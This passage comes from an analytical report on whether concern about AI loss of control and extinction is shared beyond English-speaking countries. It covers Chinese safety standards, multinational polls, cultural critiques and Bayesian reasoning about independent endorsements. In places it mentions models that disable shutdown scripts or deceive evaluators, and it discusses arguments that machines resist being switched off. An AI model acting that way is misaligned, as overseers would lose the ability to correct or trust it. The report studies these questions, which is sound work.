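This ranking depends heavily on how the three factors combine. Suppose a data leak has a 50% chance of happening in a year and would do one unit of harm, while loss of control has a 1 in 10,000 chance and would do a million units. The expected harm is 0.5 units for the leak and 100 for loss of control. The leak would deserve more attention only if the chance of losing control were below 1 in 2 million, or if nobody could yet do much about it. CAICT may believe the latter, since it asks for long-term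 monitoring and technical preparation.

Three months later, CAICT announced a new safety benchmark that adds tests for deception, self-awareness and loss of control, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. But the tests CAICT scheduled for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the benchmark, and its first published results were about agents that run on phones and other devices. Similarly, CAICT's 2024 benchmark was fairly broad, but the results it published in 2025 dealt only with hallucinations and the security of coding models. The six priorities of TC260's working group for 2026 include agents and safety guardrails, but none is specifically about loss of control.

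*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues 2026), published by the Asia Society, covers the Shanghai conference where Xi spoke. In it, Alvin Wang Graylin writes that regulators remain focused mainly on information security and political content, and that AI companies treat safety as a matter of obeying the rules. He found that loss of control was largely absent from the companies' priorities, though some safety institutes were paying it more attention. Graylin relied on conversations at a single event, but his finding agrees with that of Sheehan and Singer, who examined the written rules. They concluded that control of political content was the main force behind China's binding AI regulation, which does not include the safety framework.

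The official warnings may be mainly for show, since China wants influence over international AI rules and concern about catastrophe makes a good impression abroad. Xiaomeng Lu, another contributor to DigiChina's collection, leaves open whether the change of tone is strategic or opportunistic. *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks*, in Hürriyet Daily News, quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who thinks China has little willingness to make firm safety commitments and keep them. The Global Times, a state newspaper, dismissed Anthropic's calls in September 2026 to slow AI development as a "Cold War" tactic.

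The framework's audience counts against this explanation. TC260 releases each edition during China's own cybersecurity week, and Sheehan and Singer think it writes mainly for Chinese ministries, standards bodies and companies. A committee that only wanted to impress foreigners would have had little reason to explain disabled shutdown scripts to Chinese readers. The Communist Party also has its own reason to worry about loss of control, since an AI that escaped human control would escape the party's control too. Lu offers a plausible reason for the timing. Leaders could treat dangerous capabilities as a distant problem while Chinese models were well behind American ones, but this became harder as the gap closed.

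The record therefore fits real but low-priority concern better than pretence or alarm. An interviewee on ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* said in May 2026 that Chinese leaders had raised AI safety for discussion but "haven't made up their mind". The third edition of the framework discusses models that do not stop when told to, but it still calls promoting AI innovation the first priority.

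Legislation would be stronger evidence of commitment. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, has proposed a "safety valve" that would let the central government suspend the development or use of particular high-risk AI systems. Zhou cites scientists' warnings about misaligned superintelligence. In August 2026 a Chinese diplomat said that research on a broader AI law was speeding up. But the government first announced plans for such a law in 2023, and Zhou concedes that China's legal scholars don't all agree that the country needs one.

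## Do people outside English-speaking countries fear an AI catastrophe?

Many people do, at least in Western Europe, where pollsters have asked about it directly. In China, Japan and most poorer countries, surveys more often measure how people feel about AI in general, which doesn't reliably show whether they fear a catastrophe. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a 2025 review of opinion research, mainly covers North America and Europe and warns that its findings may not hold elsewhere.

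### Asking about extinction and loss of control

The most direct comparison comes from a poll of Britain, the United States, Canada, Germany, France and Spain that the news site Politico published in September 2026. According to Vesti.az's *Большинство жителей шести стран увидели в ИИ угрозу человечеству* (2026), between 55% and 65% of respondents in each country rated the risk of AI destroying humanity as moderate, substantial or almost inevitable, while between 22% and 33% thought it very low or nonexistent. The highest and lowest countries were only ten points apart, so the three English-speaking countries can't differ much from the other three. The majorities are less alarmed than they first appear, because on average about 26% of respondents chose "moderate", the mildest of the three answers, and 12% chose "almost inevitable".

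YouGov got much lower figures with a different question. In August 2025, it asked people in nine Western countries to pick the three most likely causes of human extinction from a list. YouGov's *English speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans* reports that only 9–16% in each country picked robots or AI, while 53–65% picked nuclear war. These results are compatible with Politico's poll, because someone can think the risk from AI is moderate and still rank several other dangers above it. A year of news about AI had also passed between the two polls. But answers to the two questions differ by around 45 points, while countries answering the same question about AI differ by at most ten.

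YouGov did find a divide over AI in general. In Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States, 31–36% expected the drawbacks to outweigh the benefits, compared with 14–27% in Denmark, France, Germany, Italy and Spain. Answers about extinction varied little, so the greater pessimism in English-speaking countries probably has other causes, such as worry about jobs. Net opinion of AI's effect on job security (positive minus negative views) was −56 in Britain and +10 in Spain.

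The best evidence from outside the West is a poll of more than 18,000 people by the British firm Public First, which covered 15 countries, including Japan, Poland, Indonesia, Vietnam, Mexico and Nigeria. In *AI becomes a top global concern*, Zhang and Johnson report that losing human control of advanced AI was among the most common fears, and that many respondents described AI "taking control". They give this result only for the whole sample, so the fear could be concentrated in the richer countries.

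Ready Research's *AI Public Opinion Polling*, a database that pools questions from many polls, reports average agreement of 61.6% with concerns about superintelligence and loss of control, and 49.2% with concerns about extinction or catastrophe. Each average covers ten countries. A smaller group of questions about extinction, from two countries, averages 28.2% agreement. These averages combine differently worded questions, so they can't be used to rank countries, but they suggest that people are more likely to agree with concerns about loss of control than about extinction.

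People who accept that a risk exists may still not act on it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Existential risk was the least effective theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people.

### Worry about AI in general

The American pollsters Pew Research Center and Gallup each published a survey of 37 countries within a week of each other in September 2026, and their results look contradictory. Pew interviewed more than 50,000 people between February and June, according to The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026). Pew asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. In most countries the concerned outnumbered the excited. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss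 Than Growth* (Silver, Wike, Fagan and Lippert, 2026) describes concern as especially widespread in high-income countries.

Gallup found more optimism than concern, although *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) notes high levels of worry in Western countries. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that positive feelings were more common than negative ones in 34 of 37 countries. The Gallup and Pew results can both be right, because someone who quite likes AI may still be more concerned than excited about its spread into daily life, and Pew's question has no answer for people who approve of AI without being excited or concerned.

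The table uses figures from APN's *Люди по всему миру рассказали, чего они ожидают от ИИ* (2026), a Russian summary of Pew's survey that lists the countries with the highest figures. "Or less" marks a country Pew surveyed that isn't among the highest on that question. "Under" marks a country where more people are excited than concerned.

| Group | Country | More concerned than excited (%) | Expect AI to destroy more jobs than it creates (%) |
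|---|---|---|---|
| English-speaking | Australia | 53 | 76 |
| English-speaking | United States | 52 | 71 |
| English-speaking | Canada | 50 | 61 |
| English-speaking | Britain | 50 or less | 61 |
| Other Western | Greece | 50 or less | 68 |
| Other Western | France | 50 or less | 60 |
| East Asian | South Korea | under 21 | 76 |
| East Asian | Japan | 50 or less | 60 or less |
| Other | Brazil | 52 | 60 or less |
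| Other | Nigeria | under 25 | 26 |

Countries within the same group can differ from each other as much as the groups do. Brazilians are as concerned as Americans, and at least 27 points more concerned than Nigerians. Concern about jobs is at least 16 points higher in South Korea than in Japan.

South Koreans are also the most likely to expect AI to widen the gap between rich and poor (54%), yet few of them are more concerned than excited. A country's general mood about AI therefore doesn't show which harms its people expect. This is true of unemployment and may also be true of catastrophe.

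In other surveys too, people in English-speaking countries are unusually anxious about AI. In 2026 the polling company Ipsos asked people in 32 countries whether products and services using AI made them nervous, and whether they made them excited. On average, 50% were nervous and 51% were excited. Ipsos' *The British reserve* reports that 62% of people in Britain were nervous and 29% were excited, which puts Britain in the same group as the United States, Canada, Ireland, Australia and New Zealand.

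Attitudes to AI also vary with a country's wealth. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* summarises a 2025 survey of about 48,000 people in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. In advanced economies, 38% thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks and 37% thought the reverse. In emerging economies, half thought the benefits were greater. People's views of the risks were similar across countries, so much of the difference seems to lie in the benefits they expect.

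The link with wealth has large exceptions. The Lloyd's Register Foundation's 2019 World Risk Poll asked people in 142 countries whether machines or robots that can think and make decisions would mostly help or mostly harm people in their country over the next 20 years. In Latin America, 49% answered "mostly harm", compared with 47% in North America, 25% in Southeast Asia and 11% in East Asia. Latin America is much poorer than North America, and East Asia includes some very rich countries. Economics Observatory's *Who trusts AI* finds that richer countries were more pessimistic in Pew's 2025 survey, but that South Korea, India, Israel and Nigeria, where people worried least, have little in common.

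### Germans, Chinese and the Japanese love of robots

In *AI Perceptions Across Cultures*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) compared 52 people in Germany with 60 in China. Each person rated a random 15 of 71 statements about what AI might do in the next decade, such as create jobs or come to see humans as a threat. They rated each statement's likelihood, risk and benefit, and how good or bad it would be overall. The Germans were more cautious and the Chinese more optimistic, but the Chinese weren't ignoring the risks. They gave risk and benefit about equal weight in their overall judgments (0.46 and 0.48), while the Germans weighted benefit about twice as heavily as risk (0.72 and 0.34).

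The study is far too small to represent either country. On average, only about 11 Germans and 13 Chinese rated each statement, and the researchers recruited them through personal contacts. Brauner and colleagues also cite a 2022 comparison by Sindermann and colleagues, which found that the Chinese participants accepted AI more readily than the Germans but found no difference in how much the two groups feared it. If that result holds more widely, a survey that measures only enthusiasm would miss much of the fear in China.

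Early tests gave little support to the idea, cited by some Japanese researchers, that Japan is especially fond of robots. In *The Influence of People's Culture and Prior Experiences with Aibo on Their Attitude Towards Robots*, Christoph Bartneck and colleagues (2007) gave 467 people from seven countries a 14-item questionnaire on negative attitudes to robots. The Americans were the most positive, the Mexicans were the most negative, and the Japanese were less positive than the stereotype suggests. About half the participants came from online communities for owners and fans of Aibo, Sony's robot dog, so the averages don't represent whole countries.

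*Does Japan Really Have Robot Mania?* (MacDorman et al., 2009) used a test that infers associations from how quickly people sort words and pictures. Staff at both an American and a Japanese university had more pleasant associations with humans than with robots, and associated weapons more strongly with robots than with humans. The study did not cover superintelligence, but its results weaken the idea that a special affection for robots keeps Japanese people from worrying about AI.

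### What AI researchers expect

Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers in 2016. Researchers from Asia expected machines to outperform people at every task in about 30 years, while those from North America expected it to take about 74. This difference was about timing rather than danger. In Grace's 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that advanced AI would lead to extinction or something equally bad.

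Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a larger survey by University College London, which asked over 4,000 researchers in more than 90 countries what worried them most about AI. Few focused on an existential threat. As with YouGov's list, a researcher who believed in a 5% chance of extinction could still name a more immediate concern, so these results don't show whether researchers in Beijing or Tokyo fear catastrophe less than those in California.

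### How answering habits can create a national gap

People differ in how readily they agree with statements and how often they choose a middle answer. Suppose that in each of two countries, 60% of people believe AI could escape human control and 40% don't. A pollster asks them to agree or disagree on a five-point scale. In the first country, 10% of the people on each side pick the middle answer, and in the second, 40% do. The pollster will report 54% agreement in the first country and 36% in the second, an 18-point gap, even though people in both countries hold the same beliefs. Comparing agreement with disagreement would reveal the problem, because the ratio is three to two in both countries.

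A habit of agreeing with any statement pushes the figure up instead. If a fifth of people have this habit and the rest answer as they believe, agreement rises from 60% to 68%. The pollster could detect this by also testing the opposite statement, that AI could not escape control, because 52% would agree with that too.

Chuansheng Chen and colleagues (1995) measured such habits in *Response Style and Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Rating Scales Among East Asian and North American Students*. Students in Japan and Taiwan chose the midpoint more often than students in Canada and the United States, though the differences were too small to change comparisons of average scores. Such differences matter more when a pollster reports only the share who chose one answer, as Pew does. In South Korea 21% were more excited than concerned and even fewer were more concerned than excited, so at least 58% must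 have said "equally both" or given no answer. South Korea's low figure for concern is therefore not good evidence that Koreans are calm about AI. In Bangladesh only 10% were more excited than concerned, yet they still outnumbered those who were more concerned than excited. Many people there may not have heard enough about AI to have a view.

Translation also complicates surveys. The English word "concerned" can mean worried or merely interested, but a Chinese translator has to choose between words such as 担心 (worried) and 关注 (paying attention), and many more people would say the second describes them.

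Pollsters also reach people in different ways. For *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), the Pew Research Center interviewed 28,333 people outside the United States, by phone in some countries and face to face in others, while its American respondents belonged to a panel that mostly answers online. In poorer countries, online polls tend to reach people who are richer, more urban and better educated than average. This may help explain why Pew found as much concern in Brazil as in the United States, while Public First placed Brazil among the most optimistic countries. The questions also differed, since Public First asked whether AI would make society better or worse.

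Trust in government can make people less worried without making them think AI is any safer. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that Southeast Asian countries are consistently the most optimistic about AI and the most trusting of their own governments to regulate it. Someone who thinks superintelligence would be extremely dangerous, but expects the state to prevent it, might tell a pollster they aren't very concerned.

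People living under censorship may also hide their opinions in surveys. *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (Erin Baggott Carter and colleagues, 2024) found that more than 90% of respondents supported the Communist Party when asked directly. Support fell to between 50% and 70% when respondents could say how many statements on a list they agreed with, without revealing which ones. AI is a much less sensitive subject than the Party, so the effect on AI surveys is probably smaller. But the Chinese government promotes AI as a national goal, and some people may be reluctant to call it a threat to humanity.

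### Why polls can't reveal where the idea came from

In mid-September 2026, Public First polled Americans for Politico after two Anthropic employees had warned that AI might destroy humanity within ten years. Sputnik's *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026) reported to Chinese readers that 17% thought the destruction of humanity almost certain and another 46% rated the risk as substantial or moderate. In Pakistan, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) carried a Turkish news agency's report of what appears to be the same poll. If a reader in Lahore later told a pollster that the risk was substantial, the answer would not show whether the idea came from that article, from an American film such as *The Terminator*, or from the reader's own thinking.

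Survey respondents can report worry about AI without having thought of the danger before the interview. A pollster who asks how likely AI is to destroy humanity supplies the idea, and the respondent only has to choose a level of risk. Open questions avoid this problem, but shared news can still influence the answers. Low worry in a country is equally weak evidence that the idea is foreign to it, since people can know an argument well and reject it.

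## Is AI existential risk a Western cultural construction?

People who call AI existential risk a Western construction may mean any of four things: that the idea began in the West, that mainly Westerners fear it, that its imagery comes from Christian end-times belief, slavery or colonial conquest, or that the argument for it needs premises only Westerners accept. Only the last claim bears directly on whether the danger is real, because a real danger could have a Western history, a Western audience and Christian imagery.

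### Where the idea began

Jan Krikke, a former Japan correspondent who writes for Asia Times, traces modern fears of runaway AI largely to two American films, *WarGames* (1983) and *The Terminator* (1984). In Krikke's account of *WarGames*, a military supercomputer heads for nuclear war because its model makes mutual annihilation the only winning move. At the end of the film, however, the computer plays out every possible war, finds that nobody wins, and concludes that the only winning move is not to play. A bigger problem for Krikke's argument is that such fears predate both films. In 1960, Wiener described a machine that wins a war game by destroying its own country, and Dneprov had already written about Suema and her scalpel.

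It is more plausible that the standard arguments were developed in English, as Good's and Omohundro's were. But other early authors lived in Prague, Moscow and Poland, which only some definitions of "the West" include. Even if every early author had been American, rejecting the idea for that reason would be the genetic fallacy of judging a belief by its source instead of by the reasons for it.

### Who feels the fear

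In 2023 Krikke wrote in Asia Times that fear of AI is "largely a Western phenomenon" and virtually absent in Asia. Joi Ito gave a fuller explanation in his 2018 essay *Why Westerners fear robots and the Japanese do not*, written when he ran the MIT Media Lab. He argued that because Shinto, Japan's indigenous religion, holds that rocks, tools and houses have spirits, humans have no special rank for a robot to threaten. He also recalled a Japanese professor showing a picture of a factory robot that wore a cap, had a name and was a colleague to the workers. *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010) gives similar examples. Shinto priests performed rituals when some factories brought in their first robots, and in 1928 some people prayed to a golden automaton built for Emperor Hirohito's accession.

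People who welcome factory robots may still fear a machine that nobody can switch off. Ito cites no survey, relying instead on the professor's talk and a remark by Osamu Tezuka that Japanese people accept robots quietly. Ito's opening example, the animated series *Neon Genesis Evangelion*, is an odd choice because its giant half-living fighting machines repeatedly go berserk and ignore their operators.

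The polls don't show a clear divide between the West and everyone else either. *Cultural and Regional Influences on Global AI Apprehension* (2026) lists existential risk among typical Western worries but acknowledges that most of the literature reflects Western viewpoints. If researchers rarely ask people elsewhere about extinction, they will find little evidence that those people fear it, even if they do.

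### Apocalypse, slavery and conquest

Geraci (2008), in *Apocalyptic AI*, identifies three main elements of early Jewish and Christian end-times belief: alienation from the present world, hope for a new heavenly one, and the expectation of living there in purified bodies. He finds all three in popular books by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected people to escape death by copying their minds into computers. The parallel is close, but both men were optimists. Moravec, for example, thought antisocial software would sell poorly. Geraci does not assess whether their predictions are accurate, because he is interested in how they influence funding and public debate.

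*The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) extends the comparison to people who fear AI. It divides end-times stories into six stages: a corrupt world, a prophecy, a time of trials, a threat to human survival, a rescue and a utopia. After fitting AI to these stages, Thelot concludes that the warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of ancient anxieties. This is a clear case of the genetic fallacy. Thelot's non-religious example is an asteroid that scientists divert at the last second, and a warning about an asteroid would fit the stages equally well whether or not one was coming. The match with AI is also loose, because Thelot takes the prophecy and the utopia from people who look forward to superintelligence and the threat to survival from people who dread it.

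In *ChatGPT, or the Eschatology of Machines* (2023), the philosopher Yuk Hui recalls a dispute about whether modern ideas are religious ones in disguise. Karl Löwith argued in 1949 that modern philosophies of history were a secular form of end-times belief. Hans Blumenberg replied in the 1960s that tracing ideas this way hides what is new in them. Hui thinks end-times imagery likewise hides what is new about AI, and that linking the singularity to theology adds nothing to our understanding of the technology. He criticises optimists as much as pessimists, since both expect an apocalyptic ending.

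The imagery may still distort people's judgement. Someone raised on stories of a last day may find it easier to picture one machine and one decisive moment than Takahashi's ecosystem, in which many AIs gradually become too important to switch off. That could bias their beliefs about how a disaster would happen without affecting whether one is likely.

Ito suggests that slavery is another source of Western fear of robots. Slaveholders feared that the people they oppressed would overthrow them, and he wonders whether this fear is "almost uniquely Judeo-Christian". Čapek's word "robot" and Wiener's remarks about slaves partly support him. But the fear can't be uniquely Judeo-Christian, and it sometimes came true. In 1250 the mamluks, soldiers whom Egypt's Muslim rulers had bought as slaves, seized power from the dynasty that owned them.

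Butler is the most suggestive case for a link to colonial conquest. He was a settler in New Zealand when he predicted that machines would supplant people, and his letter appeared about a month before British troops invaded the Waikato, a Māori region. Living there may have made it easier for him to imagine one population displacing another, though he compared future humans to horses and dogs. Omohundro's reasons for expecting a chess robot to protect its power supply don't involve plantations or colonies.

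### Would people believe it anyway?

Sometimes the origin of a belief does matter. If people would hold a belief whether or not it were true, the fact that they hold it is no evidence for it. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks opinions about AI risk into chains of reasoning, records two speakers who made this kind of argument, known as a debunking argument. They said a century of fiction about robot takeovers has taught people to see a takeover as the logical next step. Another speaker attributed the talk of existential risk to men's anxiety about losing status.

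Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that AI is extremely dangerous, then hears experts warn about it. If the experts were 90% likely to give that warning whether or not the danger was real, the estimate should stay at 10%. If they were 90% likely to give it when the danger was real but only 45% likely when it wasn't, the estimate should rise to about 18%. A successful debunking argument therefore shows that the warnings, as testimony, are not evidence of danger. It gives no reason to go below 10%, and it doesn't affect arguments that people can check for themselves.

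Dong Ting, writing for Tsinghua University and China Daily, argues that governments and companies define AI risk to suit themselves. *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (Dong 2025) argues that American talk of "frontier models" makes American companies both the source of the danger and essential partners in controlling it. European talk of trustworthy AI builds on Europe's experience of regulating data. China calls AI safety a global public good, which challenges Western dominance. The writer Adam Becker, quoted by Religion News Service, makes a related charge that people who predict destruction serve the same interests as people who promise that superintelligence will solve everything.

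Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, doubt that talk of extinction attracted investment. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold to $25.2 billion at about the time that concern about extinction rose, but they think ChatGPT probably caused both. They also point out that academics, politicians and campaigners, as well as technology executives, signed the best-known statement on extinction risk. This only partly answers the charge of self-interest, because academics can also gain attention from a warning. Dong gives the better answer that people may construct the definition of a risk for selfish reasons and still need technical research and safeguards.

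Another reason for distrust is that past predictions of the end of the world have failed. Thelot cites a list of more than 200. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) recalls that Yudkowsky, a co-author of the book, once expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity by 2010. That is a fair reason to discount his confidence. But the reviewer adds that someone who repeatedly predicts doom can still be right, and a list of predicted extinctions could never include a correct one, because no one would survive to record it.

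Fiction could also contribute to the danger it describes. Language models learn from human writing, which includes many stories about machines that turn on people. A model that disabled its shutdown script might be imitating those stories. If so, its behaviour would have a cultural origin but would be no less dangerous.

### Which premises are cultural?

Krikke's Asia Times column on the two films makes the best case that the argument depends on Western assumptions. He describes a chain in which intelligence implies the ability to form goals, goals imply agency, agency implies will, and will makes domination possible. He attributes this chain to a philosophical tradition, from Descartes onward, that treats intelligence as a property of an individual mind. In classical Chinese philosophy, by contrast, *zhi* (intelligence or wisdom) depends on situation and relationships, and Indian thought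 distinguishes several layers of knowledge.

This is a good objection to stories in which a machine becomes conscious and wants power. But Krikke also accepts that models sometimes deceive evaluators or evade constraints because doing so scores well. He calls this power-seeking a mathematical property of optimisation under imperfect rewards and says it involves no will, and Omohundro's argument requires only that property. Although Krikke rejects the idea that machines want power, he still takes the problem seriously enough to recommend outside safety audits, reporting of large training runs and legal liability.

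The philosopher Émile Torres argues that the term "existential risk" itself carries Western assumptions, because it covers the loss of humanity's long-term potential as well as extinction. In the 2023 Truthdig article *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?*, Torres objects that this potential includes conquering nature, colonising space and creating some 10⁵⁸ digital people, and ignores what Muslims or disabled people, for example, might want from the future. In Torres's view, someone who doesn't want that future loses nothing if it never comes. But Torres agrees that everyone should care about extinction itself, which would kill them and their families.

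Torres's remaining objection is technical, and people can argue about it without sharing a culture. Torres argues that nobody has given a plausible account of how an AI could kill everyone, and that appeals to technology beyond human understanding would support any conclusion. The usual reply is that a novice can expect to lose to a chess champion without knowing which moves will do it. This is reasonable, but checkmate is always possible under the rules of chess, while there may be no way for a machine to kill everyone.

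Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru have also traced the drive to build AGI to Anglo-American eugenics, in a 2024 paper presented on DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*. TESCREAL is their acronym for seven related movements, including transhumanism and effective altruism. Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* questions whether the label is informative. Even if the history is right, it explains why people want to build AGI, and discreditable motives would hardly make AGI safer. Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* traces both AI's boosters and its doomers to these movements, so their shared origin can't show which side is right.

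The table separates the technical premises of the three core claims from those that depend on culture.

| Core claim | Premise | Kind | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines may exceed human intelligence | Intelligence is skill at reaching goals | Cultural | Measure performance instead |
| Machines may exceed human intelligence | Machines can outdo people at nearly all mental tasks | Technical | Tests of ability |
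| Machines may exceed human intelligence | Each gain outweighs the difficulty of the next (needed only for an explosion) | Technical | The pace of AI research done by AI |
| Loss of control | A powerful machine is a rival | Partly cultural | Whether machines with ordinary tasks resist correction |
| Loss of control | Being switched off obstructs most goals | Technical | Decision theory and shutdown tests |
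| Loss of control | People ought to stay in charge | Cultural | No experiment |
| Goal misspecification | Stated goals leave out things people value | Technical | Comparing results with intentions |
| Goal misspecification | Makers can aim at "human values" | Partly cultural | Finding out how far people's values differ |

The definition of intelligence matters least, because Bostrom's argument requires only a machine that is good at getting results. The idea of the machine as a rival does more to shape people's expectations. *Toward a Cultural Co-Genesis of AI Ethics* (2025) points to traditions in which powerful beings appear, live among people, serve some purpose and then withdraw without endangering anyone's existence. These stories are a reminder that power doesn't imply hostility, but Indian tradition also includes Vrika, who turned his new power on the god who gave it to him. Omohundro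 concludes, rather than assumes, that a machine and its makers become rivals when they need the same resources or disagree about whether it should stay on, and Lem's regulator does harm without being anyone's rival.

Values differ most over control. The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence wants AI to follow the same ethical rules as the organization's members so that it can become "a member or a quasi-member of society", according to the guideline quoted in Carnegie Council's *Designing the Workplace with AI and Robots, with Arisa Ema*. Someone who hopes for that relationship may dislike permanent human command. But societies also stop members who break the rules, so membership still requires some way to correct a machine. The deeper disagreement is with people who would accept human extinction if intelligent machines survived, a position that Yamakawa has sometimes suggested and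 that no fact about machines could refute.

The cultural critique can add to the case for concern, because cultural differences make goal misspecification harder to avoid. *Culture in the Code* (2026) argues that aligning AI with "human" values often means aligning it with Western ones. Suppose a hospital's AI system is designed to always tell patients their diagnosis first. In a family that expects relatives to hear bad news first, the system will cause distress even though it does exactly what its designers intended.

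### Calm has a history too

If culture can explain why some people fear AI, it can also explain why others don't. In a later column for Asia Times, Krikke contrasts Western guilt about inventions such as Frankenstein's monster with Chinese confidence in human stewardship. He traces that confidence to Confucian, Daoist and Buddhist traditions in which intelligence is part of nature, and to a belief that the institutions that managed industrialisation can manage AI. Bing Song has found similar reasons for calm in the same traditions. West German engineers promised that humans would master machines partly to defend their profession, and Kolman believed socialism would remove the danger.

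Each of these people might have been just as calm if AI were extremely dangerous, so the debunking argument applies to them too, and their reasons need checking like anyone else's. In his 2023 column, Krikke reassured readers that all AI systems were limited to specific tasks and did not make up facts. Chatbots now write software, translate and discuss medicine, and they do make up facts. China's record of managing industrialisation is better evidence, but it comes from factories and railways, which had no goals that stopping them would frustrate.

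## Does independent rediscovery show that the arguments are sound?

If thinkers in Poland, the Soviet Union and the United States had each independently worked out the same argument about AI, good reasoning would be one of the likelier explanations. But few of them were that isolated, and their agreement is weaker evidence of good reasoning to the extent that it comes from shared reading.

### Discoveries made more than once

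The American sociologist Robert Merton (1961) argued in *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery* that repeated discovery is normal in science. He called discoveries that several people make separately "multiples", and held that every discovery is in principle a multiple. *Classics in Historiography of Science*, an essay on Merton's work, gives the example of Henry Cavendish, many of whose discoveries remained unknown after his death until other people made them again.

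In a sequel, *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), Merton wrote that multiples confirm the truth of a discovery, but added that people have sometimes reached errors independently too. He explained multiples by noting that scientists who are far apart still work from the same stock of knowledge and respond to the same social and intellectual forces. A mistake in that stock can therefore mislead several of them at once. Most of Merton's "independent" discoverers would count in this report as elaborating a common source.

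Much larger data sets give Merton some support. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, searched more than 40 million journal articles for papers that had separately displaced the same earlier reference. They concluded that breakthroughs usually come as multiples. But the number of finders per discovery had a long tail, which doesn't fit the Poisson distribution Merton assumed. Chance events follow that distribution when they occur independently at a steady average rate. The long tail may arise because researchers concentrate on the same problems.

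Rediscovery matters most when people can't check a result directly. Three men separately defined algorithmic complexity in the 1960s, but mathematicians would accept the theorems about it even if only one of them had, because they can check the proofs. Nobody can yet check a forecast about superintelligence that way, so people may be tempted to count how many others believe it.

### What three endorsements are worth

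A simple example shows how much the count depends on independence. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that the worry about AI is sound, or odds of 1 to 4. Suppose also that a thinker who considers the worry has a 60% chance of endorsing it if it is sound and a 20% chance if it isn't. An endorsement is then three times as likely if the worry is sound, so by Bayes' rule one endorsement triples the odds to 3 to 4, which is a probability of 3/7, or about 43%.

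If three thinkers judge independently, each endorsement multiplies the odds by three, so together they multiply the odds by 27. The odds become 27 to 4, which is a probability of 27/31, or about 87%. "Independent" here means that if we already knew whether the worry was sound, one thinker's verdict wouldn't help us predict another's.

If the second and third thinkers only repeat the first, they are certain to endorse the worry once the first has. So their endorsements multiply the odds by one, and the probability stays at 43%.

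Real cases are usually in between. Suppose the second thinker copies the first with probability 0.8 and otherwise judges alone. After the first endorsement, the second thinker endorses the worry with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.92 if it is sound, and 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.84 if it isn't. The ratio is only about 1.095. The third thinker contributes the same factor, so the combined ratio is 3 × 1.095 × 1.095, or about 3.6. The odds that the worry is sound are then 3.6 to 4, a probability of about 47%.

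| Second and third thinkers | Factor on the odds | Probability that the worry is sound |
|---|---|---|
| Judge independently | 27 | 87% |
| Each copy the first with probability 0.2 | 10.7 | 73% |
| Each copy the first with probability 0.8 | 3.6 | 47% |
| Always copy the first | 3 | 43% |

The starting figures are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend much on them. Two extra thinkers who mostly copy add 4 percentage points, while two independent ones add 44.

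### Different models, same answer

People can also agree because their different simplified models lead to the same conclusion. In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, Levins (1966) recommended looking for such agreement. Every model of a living population contains false simplifications, so a biologist can't tell from one model whether a result comes from the biology or from the simplifications. Levins called a result robust if several models that simplify in different ways all produce it.

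One of his robust results was that species in an uncertain environment tend to evolve broad niches, meaning that they can live in a wide range of conditions. He derived it from three models, one of which included genetics while the other two ignored it. He also gave an example of agreement that misleads. In a standard equation for population growth,

dx/dt = rx(K − x)/K

x is the size of the population, r is its natural growth rate and K is the number the environment can support. The equation suggests that a high r leads to a smaller population on average, and another biologist had found the same result in a different set of equations for predators and prey. Levins pointed out that in both models a high r also makes an overcrowded population crash faster, which nobody had intended r to mean.

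Subtracting a term px for deaths from outside predators can reverse the result. The population then settles at K(1 − p/r). If K is 1,000 and p is 0.1, a growth rate of 0.2 gives a population of 500, and a growth rate of 0.5 gives 800.

The biologist Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober criticized the method in 1993. They argued that if people know that one of the models is true, then whatever all the models imply is true. But if all the models are false, or nobody knows whether any is true, the models' agreement proves nothing. Bycroft (2010), in *Going Outside the Model*, quotes their conclusion that robustness has a "highly problematic" bearing on whether a proposition is true.

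Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, replied that the models share a core, C, and differ in their other assumptions, V₁, V₂ and so on. If C combined with each V leads to the same result, and the Vs cover all the possibilities, then C leads to that result on its own. Agreement among the models therefore shows that the result follows from the core, but observation is needed to show whether the core is true. The philosopher Michael Weisberg also defended the method, in *Robustness Analysis* (2006). But Bycroft thinks these replies miss the main criticism, that it is hard to ensure the models are independent.

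The argument that a machine would resist being switched off resembles both of Levins's examples. Its core assumption is that the machine has a fixed goal, and its conclusion is robust because it holds for nearly any such goal. But a small change can reverse the result, as in Levins's predator example. This happens with Russell's uncertain robot and with an AIXI agent whose rewards are all negative. Finding more authors who assume a fixed goal would not help establish whether real machines have one.

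### Who is missing from the count

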